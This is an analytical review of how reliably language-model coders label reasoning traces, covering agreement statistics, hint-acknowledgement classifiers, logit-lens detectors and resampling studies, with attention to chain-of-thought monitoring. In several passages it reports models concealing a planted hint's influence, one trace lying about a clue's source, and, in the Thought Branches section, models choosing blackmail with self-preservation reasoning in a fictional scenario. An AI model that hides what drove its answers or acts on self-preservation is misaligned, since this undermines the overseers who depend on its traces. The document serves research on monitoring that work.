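Researchers often report a single kappa as the reliability of a model coder, but that kappa can measure agreement between different sets of coders or runs. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared a model's labels with its own labels on a second run. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) compared the labels of three models with each other. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) compared a model's labels with those of two people.

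| Study | Comparison | What the coder labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | One model, two runs | Whole trace, four categories | 0.68 |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | Three models | Each sentence, six categories | 0.72 |
| Xiros and colleagues | One model and two people | Whole trace, two categories | 0.94 |

Taken at face value, the table suggests that models agree with people better than they agree with themselves. The tasks explain the difference.

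Cox and colleagues altered the internal activity of small models to push them towards wrong answers, then had GPT-5-mini judge whether each resulting trace contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from what the trace stated. These two judgments determine which of four labels the trace gets. For example, a trace with true premises and a conclusion that follows is "sound", and one with a false premise and a conclusion that doesn't follow is "hallucination".

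When GPT-5-mini judged 200 of the traces again, it gave the same answer to the first question for 92% of them and to the second for 89.5%. The combined label, which changes if either answer does, stayed the same for 81.5% (kappa 0.68, calculated from the published table). Wherever the two labels differ, at least one is wrong, so the average accuracy of the two runs cannot exceed 91%. The second run also labelled more traces as hallucination, 122 compared with 108 in the first. A study that compared two groups of traces coded on different occasions could mistake a shift like this for a real difference between the groups.

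Low self-agreement limits how accurate a coder can be, but high self-agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistakes. Every trace in this sample ended in a wrong answer, so none could be sound. GPT-5-mini still labeled five of them sound on the first run and two on the second, both among the original five.

Gjølbye and colleagues used the majority vote of three small open models to label every sentence in models' solutions to programming, mathematics and logic problems. The three models' labels differed mostly on whether a sentence was a self-correction or a change of strategy. The definitions make the two easy to confuse, since one example of self-correction begins "No, that's wrong because..." and one example of a change of strategy begins "Actually, this won't work because...". To tell them apart, a coder has to know whether the model went on to repair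 a step or abandon the approach, which the sentence alone may not show. One of the study's findings depends on this distinction, because it links a pattern in some models' internal activity to changes of strategy but not to self-corrections.

The kappa of 0.72 shows that three models can apply the definitions fairly consistently. Gjølbye and colleagues report no comparison with human labels, so this agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. A majority vote also cannot remove an error that two of the three models share.

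Xiros and colleagues studied how models respond to mathematics problems that have no solution. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labelled each trace according to whether the solver had tried to answer the problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 of the traces. The model's kappa with each researcher was 0.94, and the researchers' kappa with each other was 0.96. If the two labels were about equally common, the model disagreed with each researcher on three of the 100 traces, and the researchers disagreed with each other on two.

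This task is much easier than labelling sentences because the coder only chooses between two categories and doesn't have to decide where a step begins or what a fragment refers to. The coder also has many chances to notice a trace's conclusion. Under most of the study's prompts, the solver had to put a verdict such as "unsolvable" in a box at the end, where the coder could read it. A kappa of 0.94 on this task is therefore no reason to expect similar agreement on a question like "Is this sentence a check?"

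The human coders worked from the same prompt as the model, so any fault in it would have affected both. The article describes the label as the dominant behaviour throughout the trace, but the prompt tells coders to judge by the solver's final position. A solver that works at a problem for two pages and gives up in the last line would get different labels under the two rules. Coders who all follow the prompt will agree about that trace, so the mismatch with the article's description will not lower their kappa.

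### Prompts, context, answers and versions

A model coder's labels can change even when the codebook's definitions stay the same. In Ren and colleagues' study, adding one positive and one negative example to the prompt cut the odds of a correct label for sub-goals by 44% but had no significant effect on the other five codes. They suggest that examples can constrain a model when people express the same thing in many ways. Codebooks for human coders normally include examples, so researchers who adapt one into a prompt should test it with and without them.

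It is also unclear how much of the text a coder should see. Ren and colleagues tried giving the coder between zero and ten previous segments and chose five, but each test used only 20 segments. For new conclusions, accuracy was 60% with three previous segments and 65% with five, a difference of one correctly coded segment. Seeing *later* text may matter more for traces, because "that can't be right" is a self-correction only if the model then corrects something. Gjølbye and colleagues gave their judges the full reasoning text. A monitor that reads a trace as the model writes it has only the text so far, so researchers need to test its coder without later text.

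Knowing whether a trace's final answer was correct may also influence coders. Cox and colleagues told GPT-5-mini both the correct answer and the model's wrong one, which makes false premises easier to find but may also encourage a coder to find fault with sound steps. Gjølbye and colleagues withheld whether the answer was correct. A monitor usually doesn't have the correct answer, so good results from a coder that had it may not carry over to monitoring. Labelling the same sample with and without the answer would measure the effect.

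Developers replace models faster than researchers publish. Ren and colleagues' three models all date from 2024, and their article appeared in June 2026, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. But a newer model is not necessarily a safe replacement as a coder. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that errors remained correlated when each vendor's higher-tier model did the grading. Two coders can also have nearly the same kappa but apply a single label at very different rates, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did on Schoenfeld's categories. If a developer changes coders while tracking how often its models disclose shortcuts, an apparent trend may reflect only the change of coder. To check for this, the developer can run both coders on a fixed set of human-labelled segments before switching, and recode some of the older traces with the new coder.

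## Three classifiers that disagree on whether a trace acknowledges a hint

Coders can also disagree because they define the same label differently. The best-documented case comes from experiments where researchers plant a hint at an answer and check whether the model's trace acknowledges it.

### The hint experiment

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known version of this test, which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

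The results resemble those of Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. But researchers can ask a model the same question with and without the hint and look for the hint's influence in each case.

A changed answer does not prove that the hint influenced the model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that models changed 1–5% of their answers for unrelated reasons, such as leftover randomness or sensitivity to wording. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) explains how much one can conclude. Suppose a model picks an option 5% of the time without a hint and 25% of the time with it. The hint must then have influenced at least 20 of every 25 such answers, or 80%, but the experiment cannot identify which ones. A model that always disclosed the hint's influence could therefore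 still score below 100%.

### One set of traces, three rates

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how far the measured rate depends on the classifier. Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of five types of hint, always pointing to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to that option. Young then used three classifiers to decide whether each of those traces acknowledged the hint:

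- A phrase search counts any match with a list of set phrases, such as "professor suggests" or "previous conversation".
- A combined classifier starts with the same search and sends traces without a match to a panel of three models, which decide by majority vote.
- A single model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads every trace.

The panel and Sonnet had the same instructions, which were to answer yes only if the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the trace depended on it to reach the answer. A hint that the trace mentioned only to dismiss, question or check did not count.

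The phrase search found acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces, the combined classifier in 82.6% and Sonnet in 69.7%. The first figure is doubtful because Young's breakdown by model averages about 74% but the breakdown by type of hint averages 82%, and both should cover the same traces. The counts for the other two classifiers are consistent with each other, so they are safer to compare.

| Source of the hint | Traces | Combined: yes | Sonnet: yes | Yes from combined only | Yes from Sonnet only | Kappa |
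|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97% | 54% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 69% | 36% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60% | 70% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 81% | 78% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88% | 79% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

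For the professor hints (Young calls them sycophancy hints), the combined classifier and Sonnet both answered yes on 1,095 traces and both answered no on 54, so they agreed on 1,149 of 2,034, or 56.5%. The combined classifier answered yes 97.2% of the time and Sonnet 53.9%, so chance agreement is 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.537. Kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

The combined classifier also accepted nearly every trace that Sonnet accepted, as we would expect if Sonnet was applying a stricter version of the same rule. Only 2 traces got a yes from Sonnet alone, whereas random labelling at these rates would have produced about 30. A kappa this low usually suggests that at least one coder was labelling almost at random, but here the rates of yes were so different that kappa could not have exceeded 0.064 even without those 2 traces.

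A difference in definition is the best explanation for most of the 883 traces. Sonnet's instructions were to reject mere mentions, which the phrase search accepts. Missed acknowledgements could also produce a one-sided split, and Sonnet received at most 8,000 characters of each trace, with the middle of longer ones removed. But it accepted 96% of Qwen3.5-27B's traces with grader hints and 24% of those with professor hints, so it was not missing acknowledgements in general.

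Young attributes the disagreements in the table to different definitions rather than measurement error, but different definitions can't explain all of them. On 722 traces across the five types of hint, about a quarter of the disagreements, only Sonnet answered yes. The phrase search had found nothing in these traces, and the panel had then answered no to the same question Sonnet was given. The panel received only 4,000 characters, so it may have missed the end of long traces, where a model settles on its answer. Otherwise, either the panel or Sonnet misjudged the trace.

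For grader hints, the classifiers gave different labels to 543 of the 2,829 traces. Their overall rates differ by only 2.9 percentage points because the two kinds of disagreement nearly cancel out.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

A codebook could separate the two definitions as follows.

**Mentions the hint.** The answer is yes if the trace refers to the hint or its source in any words, even to question or reject it. The answer is no if the trace only argues for the option the hint favours.

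The code **gives the hint as a reason** is "yes" if the trace presents the hint as grounds for its answer, for example by deferring to the hint or using it to settle a doubt. The code is "no" if the trace only notes, checks or dismisses the hint, even if it ends with the hinted answer.

Suppose a question asks which of four metals melts at the lowest temperature. The model correctly chooses tin when it has no hint, but switches to lead when the question includes a professor's opinion that the answer is lead. These three traces are invented:

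| Trace | Mentions the hint | Gives it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd have said tin, but the professor says lead and must know something I don't. Lead." | Yes | Yes |
| "The professor says lead. Let me check. Lead is soft and melts over a camp stove, so it must be the lowest. Lead." | Yes | No |
| "Lead is soft and melts over a camp stove, so it must be the lowest. Lead." | No | No |

The acknowledgement rate is 67% under the first rule and 33% under the second, and two careful coders could agree perfectly under either rule. Young's classifiers disagreed on traces like the second one, which names the professor but presents the answer as the result of an independent check, although the model had chosen tin without the hint. The third trace makes the same argument without mentioning the professor.

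Published studies have used many versions of these rules. Chua and Evans told their judge to accept a trace only if it described how the hint had changed the answer, not if it merely repeated the hint. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives its judge deliberately lenient instructions to count any sign that the model was aware of the hint, even if the model disagreed with it. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses text patterns, one of which matches the hint's equation word for word. The second invented trace would count as an acknowledgement under the lenient instructions but not under Chua and Evans's.

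Similar definitions can give similar rates even in different studies. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a professor's opinion 59% of the time. In Young's data, the rate for the same model and kind of hint was 62% with Sonnet as the classifier. The match may be partly luck, because the wording of the hints and the version of the model differed.

Changing the definition can also reverse a conclusion about which hints models conceal. In a third paper on nearly the same cases, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched for single words such as "professor" and "expert". About 97% of the traces with professor hints contained one, and Young concluded that models were most open about this type, although Sonnet had given it the second-lowest acknowledgment rate of the five. Single words can also produce false matches. For example, the list for hints about an earlier answer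 includes "consistent", which a model might easily use to describe the evidence.

### What happens to the rankings

If a stricter definition lowered every model's rate by the same amount, researchers could still compare models within a study. Chua and Evans reported that rewording the judge's instructions changed the rates but affected all models similarly.

In Young's data, the models' ranking depends on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the combined classifier, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth under the combined classifier and third under Sonnet. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.67, but with only 12 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the two classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

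Qwen's fall comes largely from the professor hints, where its traces almost always contained an acknowledging phrase but Sonnet seldom judged that the professor's opinion was a reason for the answer. The effect on Qwen's overall rate depends on how many of its cases involved a professor. *Lie to Me* also gives Sonnet's rates with every type of hint weighted equally, and on that measure Qwen ranks third. Its rank therefore depends on both the definition of acknowledgement and the method of averaging. For someone choosing a model to monitor, a table of rates by type of hint would be more useful than either ranking.

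DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate is 94.8% under the combined classifier and 74.8% under Sonnet, while Chen and colleagues reported 39%. Only the 20-point gap between the first two rates is clearly due to the classifier. The 36-point gap between 74.8% and 39% has several possible causes, since Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues and the model may have changed in the meantime.

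### Which rule a monitor needs

The stricter rule is better for measuring whether models disclose what influenced them. A trace that mentions a professor but then presents the answer as independently reached is misleading if the professor's opinion determined the answer.

A monitor that used only the strict rule would miss some of the traces it most needs to catch. Suppose a model finds a stolen answer key, writes "I shouldn't use this", works through the question and gives the stolen answer anyway. The trace doesn't give the key as a reason, so the strict rule would group it with traces that never mention the key. Under the broader rule, the trace counts as a mention, and a reviewer can compare the answer with the key. A monitor should therefore flag mentions first, then check separately whether the trace gives the hint as a reason.

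A rule that flags every mention of a hint will also flag models that notice the hint and rightly ignore it. Young's study can't show how often this would happen, because it classified only traces where the model switched to the hinted answer. A test of a monitor also needs traces where the hint had no effect. If most models repeat whatever is in the prompt, the rule would flag nearly everything, and a developer might have to restrict it to sources the model was not allowed to use.

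In ordinary use, a monitor also has no list of planted hints to search for. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested a detector under conditions closer to these. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. The detector, OpenAI's o3, received the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the model had used one. It identified 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not.

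METR also compared two definitions of faithfulness and got very different results. The strict definition required the trace to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepted traces that showed every major step of working the clue out. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace fails the strict definition because the model lies about the source, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation.

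The detector could succeed without any acknowledgement in the trace, probably because an answer that appears without a valid solution is suspicious. Coders could therefore also record whether the work in the trace supports the answer. This would be less useful on multiple-choice questions, where a model can easily construct a plausible argument for a wrong option, as in the third invented trace. If only 1% of traces used a clue, about four in five of the detector's flags would be false alarms.

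### Silence about a hint

Under either rule, most studies count a trace that never mentions the hint as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such a trace may only be incomplete, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They sampled many traces per question and measured how often at least one in a group mentioned the hint. With professor hints, this happened in about 90% of groups of 16 for gemma-3-4b-it, a small model. Larger groups made little difference when the hint was in metadata.

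The 90% figure is weaker support than it seems, because a group of 16 traces would contain at least one mention of the hint 89% of the time even if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning it. A monitor usually reads only the one trace the model produced, and 87% of those traces would not mention the hint. The monitor would lack that information whether the cause was concealment or compression.

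### How far the study can be trusted

One objection to Young's comparison is that the classifiers were never meant to measure the same thing. The phrase search finds mentions of the hint, while Sonnet is instructed to judge reliance on it, so they should not be expected to agree. Kappa measures reliability only when coders are trying to follow the same rules, so a kappa of 0.06 is not evidence that either rule is unreliable.

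Young largely accepts this, describing the classifiers as stricter and looser versions of a related idea. The comparison is still useful because researchers report results from all such rules as "faithfulness" and readers compare them. But Young goes too far in concluding that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model. The share of traces that mention a hint and the share that give it as a reason could both be objective, and using one name for both would still cause confusion.

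The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of the definition from that of the coder, since the phrase search and Sonnet differ in both. Young could have isolated the effect of the definition by having Sonnet apply each rule to every trace, and the effect of the coder by having the panel apply the strict rule to every trace. The panel saw only the traces without a matching phrase, so it probably never read most of the 883 professor-hint traces on which the classifiers disagreed.

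The study has a single author and no human labels. Young acknowledges the lack of labels and says that labelling 10,276 cases by hand was infeasible, but a sample would have been enough to test the main claim. Two people could apply both rules to 200 of the disputed traces in a few days. If they agreed that most of these traces mention the professor without giving the opinion as a reason, Young's explanation would be right. If they often found that the trace did rely on the professor, Sonnet would have been missing acknowledgements. Young has published the traces and all three sets of labels, so other researchers could still run this test. Zaman and Srivastava did check their judge against their own labels and found 80% agreement, so a measured rate could still contain a good deal of error.

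## Coders who agree with each other but not with the model's internals

Researchers usually test a coder against human labels, but people and language models both judge a trace by its text. Researchers can also check a coder against evidence from outside the text, such as a model's internal activity or the effect of removing a step. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used three language models as judges to sort traces into five categories. The judges agreed well with each other by one measure, but their majority label matched the label based on internal activity in only 24% of cases.

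### Estimating when a model has settled on an answer

The study covered nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each step, the researchers used the logit lens to estimate whether the model had committed to the correct answer. A language model converts the activity of its last layer into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which shows roughly what the model would write next if it skipped the remaining layers. The researchers counted the model as committed if the correct answer's probability was above 0.3.

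The researchers then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. Suppose a trace has ten steps, the probability jumps above 0.3 at step 3, and the answer first appears in the text at step 8. The internal signal and the text differ at steps 3 to 7, so they match at five of the ten steps. Average agreement was 61.9%, but it ranged from 4% to 92%, mostly depending on the task.

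Five detectors sorted the mismatches.

| Category | What the detector looks for | Share of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | Signal and text disagree, and the signal barely moves between steps | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The signal changes sharply, but the text has not newly stated the answer | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | Signal and text disagree, and the signal is strong | 15.5% |
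| Silent error correction | A run of disagreement ends without any correction in the text | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The signal settles at least two steps before the text states the answer | 1.4% |

Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that models often settle on an answer and then keep writing plausible reasoning that contributes little to it.

### Why the judges rarely matched the detectors

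The three judges gave each of 300 traces a single label, and 82% of their labels were premature convergence. The detectors mostly label individual steps. In the ten-step example, premature convergence describes the whole trace, but the detectors could also report hidden reasoning at step 3 and confabulated steps from 4 to 7. A judge who chose premature convergence would disagree with a reference label of confabulated steps, even though both labels describe the same early commitment.

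The categories also overlap. In one audit, 68.4% of mismatched steps met the criteria for more than one category. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this figure overstates the overlap in the full data, since it comes from the most severe cases, and that the audit had to estimate the internal signal from the text. In a larger pool, 73% of traces triggered only one detector strongly. But premature convergence never occurred alone there, and its severity had a 0.94 correlation with the severity of contradictory states. Asking for one label per trace forces judges to choose between categories that often apply together.

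The researchers interpret the low match as evidence that confabulated steps look like genuine deliberation to anyone who reads only the text. The experiment can't show this because all five options describe a mismatch, so no judge could have answered that the reasoning looked genuine. According to the study's appendix, the judges also saw summary signals from the detection system, although the main text describes them as having only the trace.

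We still can't learn much about the detectors' labels from the judges' labels. If the 300 traces were spread evenly over the five categories, a judge that always answered "premature convergence" would have matched the detectors on 20% of them. Three people who labelled 100 traces agreed with each other about as well as the models did, but they too saw a summary of the internal signal. The study doesn't report how often they matched the detectors.

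### Fleiss' kappa, AC1 and rare categories

The judges' agreement looks good on Gwet's AC1 (0.78) but poor on Fleiss' kappa (0.36). Fleiss' kappa extends the idea of kappa to three or more coders. It counts how often pairs of coders agree and, like Krippendorff's alpha, estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels.

AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. It multiplies each category's share of the pooled labels by 1 minus that share, adds the results, and divides the sum by the number of categories minus 1. With two categories, chance agreement calculated this way cannot exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* explains that Gwet considered chance agreement above 0.5 a fault in kappa.

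The difference is largest when a category is rare, as misbehaviour usually is. Suppose two coders look for sabotage in 1,000 segments.

| | Coder B: flag | Coder B: no flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: flag | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Coder A: no flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two coders agree on 980 of the 1,000 segments, or 0.98. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.961, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961) = 0.49. For AC1, chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.039, so AC1 is (0.98 − 0.039) / (1 − 0.039) = 0.98. Each coder flagged 20 segments, and the other flagged only 10 of those, so agreement on flagged segments is 0.50.

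Now suppose each coder flags 20 segments that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 960. Kappa falls to −0.02, but AC1 is still 0.96. A developer who used AC1 to compare two monitors with these results would conclude that they were nearly interchangeable, even though they never flagged the same segment.

Medical researchers also have good reasons to be wary of kappa. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe the paradox that kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost everything, and recommend considering AC1. But the two coefficients need different standards, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against interpreting AC1 with the scales written for kappa. The comparison of kappa and AC1 mentioned above does this when it calls an AC1 of 0.757 "substantial" where kappa for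 the same ratings was 0.565. For a monitor, which exists to find rare cases, kappa's low value is more informative than AC1's higher one. Agreement on flagged segments is better still because it is easy to interpret.

The gap between the judges' two scores has the same cause. The share of labels in each category implies a chance agreement of about 0.68 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.08 for AC1. With an observed agreement of 0.80, these values reproduce both published coefficients. Li, Yang and colleagues prefer AC1 because one category dominates. But the sample was stratified, so the imbalance may come mainly from judges who kept giving the same answer, and kappa is useful here because it discounts such agreement. Even kappa, the lower score, may overstate the judges' reliability, because language models often share errors.

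### What the internal signal measures

Labels based on activations are also proxies, and the rule for confabulated steps is looser than its description. The rule requires a disagreement and a signal that barely moves, but not a high probability. A step therefore also qualifies if the text already contains the correct answer and the signal stays low, even though a low signal suggests that the model has not settled on an answer. This could easily happen on a multiple-choice question, where a trace that only repeats the options may contain the correct one.

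Two of the study's results suggest that such cases are common. About 85% of confabulated steps came from traces without premature convergence, so in most cases the signal had not settled long before the text did. Gemma 3 27B also compresses its output probabilities so much that most of the detectors could not respond, and all 5,880 of its mismatches were classified as confabulated steps. This shows how easily the category can take in steps that fit nowhere else, although its share is still 56.5% without that model.

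The researchers examined 1,704 confabulated steps more closely and found that the correct answer's probability averaged 0.85. The model's preferred answer never changed during these steps, which they call a key finding, but this was close to guaranteed because they had selected steps where the probability barely moved. The 1,704 steps are also less than 2% of the confabulated steps they found.

In another of their examples, a model wrote an inequality that proves a minimum of 16. The internal probability of the answer was 0 at that step and 1 at the next, where the model wrote that the minimum value is 16. The logit lens apparently detected that the model was about to write the answer, not that it had worked it out.

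Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this confusion in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%). A probe trained to find the eventual answer from the same activity succeeded 22.1% of the time, close to its chance level of 18.6%. Accuracy for the eventual answer rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote it to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

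Han and colleagues also found a counterexample. When Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions with its thinking mode on, the probes read the final answer much more easily than the next candidate. The model, the questions and the type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so the researchers can't say what reversed the result.

Other evidence on early commitment is also mixed. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on a broad knowledge test, the answer could often be read from the model's internals well before the trace revealed it, but this depended on the model and on how hard the task was for it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen models after their first step on grade-school maths problems and asked for the answer. At that point, the models gave the correct answer to fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved. *How Post-Training Influences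 Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) adds that reading an answer from a model's activity doesn't show that the model would give that answer at that point.

### Cutting and replacing steps

Li, Yang and colleagues also intervened in the models, first by suppressing the part of the internal activity that corresponds to the answer token. In one model, this changed whether the answer was correct on 11 of 20 planning problems, but on some other tasks it had no effect. They tried four strengths of suppression and reported results for the most effective. Only the weakest simply removes the signal. The strongest reverses it and makes it nine times as large, which reduced some outputs to repeated fragments of a word. The effects therefore partly reflect damage to the model.

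In another test, the researchers cut 2,088 traces at a confabulated step and asked for the answer immediately. The models were right 7.8 percentage points more often than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points more often than after a cut at a nearby one. But the researchers had chosen the confabulated step at which the correct answer was most probable, so a good result was likely whether or not the later steps were useful. The advantage over nearby steps also disappeared on the harder maths and science problems.

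Replacing text gives better evidence. When the researchers replaced a confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced other steps. Confabulated steps therefore seem to matter less than others, but corrupting almost any single step did little harm.

### Thought Anchors

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used a more natural intervention, in which the model itself writes the replacement. They took 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard maths problems. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories: problem setup, plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management (including backtracking), result consolidation, self-checking and final answer.

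To measure a sentence's importance, they

1. let the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it could write something else there;
2. let it continue 100 times from just after the sentence;
3. kept only the runs from step 1 in which the new sentence had a different meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity; and
4. compared the final answers in the two sets using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ.

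Suppose the model answers "19" in 80% of runs with the sentence and 40% without it, and "20" in the rest. The divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.38.

Planning and uncertainty management had the largest effects. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer, ranked computation highest. The two methods measure different things. A calculation changes what the model can answer at that point, but the model may have been certain to do that calculation once it had chosen a plan.

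One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was on course to answer 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. Its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence did not reveal this change because it had not yet done the conversion.

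The pattern held in a second model, but the evidence comes from only ten problems, which the researchers chose because the model solved them 25–75% of the time. The method also takes a lot of computation, about 14,400 continuations for an average trace of 144 sentences. Bogdan and colleagues offered a method that takes less computation and works by blocking attention to a sentence. This is the method that later gave little support to ReasoningFlow's links. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that it measures changes in the model's predictions at a later sentence, rather than the effect on the sentence the model actually wrote.

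Some of the same researchers soon found a larger problem, since a model may write a removed idea again later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how many times they had to resample before an idea stopped reappearing, and calculated importance only from runs in which it never returned. They applied this method to traces in which four models decided to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario.

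Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and their absence hardly affected the decision. Plans to use the compromising information mattered more. Under the original measure, all the categories had looked about equally important.

A coder looking for motives would certainly flag the sentence about survival and would interpret it correctly. But the sentence may not reflect why the model chose blackmail, since the model usually made the same choice without it. The experiment doesn't rule out self-preservation as a cause, because the scenario threatened the model in every run, and that threat could influence the decision without the model mentioning it.

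Macar and colleagues also studied traces that never mentioned a hint that had influenced the answer. They moved the opening sentences of each trace to a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had apparently biased many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered, since "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint. A scheme that labels one segment at a time can easily miss this influence because it is spread across many segments.

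### Judged and measured importance

If a step's text showed how much the step mattered, a monitor could skip the compute-heavy resampling. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can judge a step's importance from its text. They measured importance as the change a step makes to the probability that the model reaches the answer it eventually gave, estimated from 50 continuations at each step. Unlike the divergence in *Thought Anchors*, this measure shows whether a step moves the model towards that answer or away from it. They counted a step as consequential if they could be 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

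In one geometry solution, the model first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which changed nothing. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the probability rose from 52% to 94%. The second step names a specific possible error, so Du and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe the two as indistinguishable from the text alone. Still, most coding schemes would give both the same label.

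Only about 2% of steps were consequential in the researchers' main test, which used maths solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off. They asked four models, each at least as large as Qwen3-1.7B, to rate every step, and scored each ranking by how well it put the consequential steps at the top. A random ranking would score about 0.02. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect judge would score below 1, so they estimated a ceiling by using half of the continuations to predict the results of the other half. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored a ninth of the ceiling on problems like those in the training set and a sixth of it on a separate competition.

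Training the models on measured importance helped, but mainly for solutions with wrong answers. The trained models scored 0.18–0.32 on these, against a ceiling of around 0.6, and only 0.065–0.10 on solutions with correct answers, where the ceiling was similar. Du and colleagues suggest that part of the difference is spurious, because a model without thinking mode often produces its wrong answer suddenly in the last step, which is easy to spot.

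The judges were fairly small models, so stronger ones might do better. But a step's importance here depends on what the model would have written without it, which a single trace doesn't show. If the model would almost always have found the same result another way, a step can be essential to the argument and still have an importance of zero, and even a reader who understands the step perfectly may have no way of knowing this.

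A step's functional label gives some information about its importance. In correct solutions, steps that managed uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential, as in *Thought Anchors*. But most steps with that label made no measurable difference, so the label can help a reviewer choose where to look but can't establish what changed the answer.

### Operations that can be told apart in activations

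Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) offer more encouraging evidence in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. They asked whether a model's internal activity differs with the kind of step it is writing. Their eight categories, based on George Pólya's 1945 problem-solving guide, include recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts and doing arithmetic.

GPT-5 labelled the segments. Three people also independently labelled a sample of 84, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67, and GPT-5 matched the human majority in 76% of cases. The researchers then trained probes to recognise the categories and tested them on unseen problems. They measured how often a probe ranked a segment from a category above one from outside it, which guessing would do half the time. In Qwen3-8B, the probes did this 94% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw only which words the segment contained and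 72% for one that saw only its position in the trace.

The model's activity also differed when the same word appeared in different kinds of step, and blocking access to the preceding text weakened this pattern. The categories therefore correspond to differences the model represents, not only to differences in wording.

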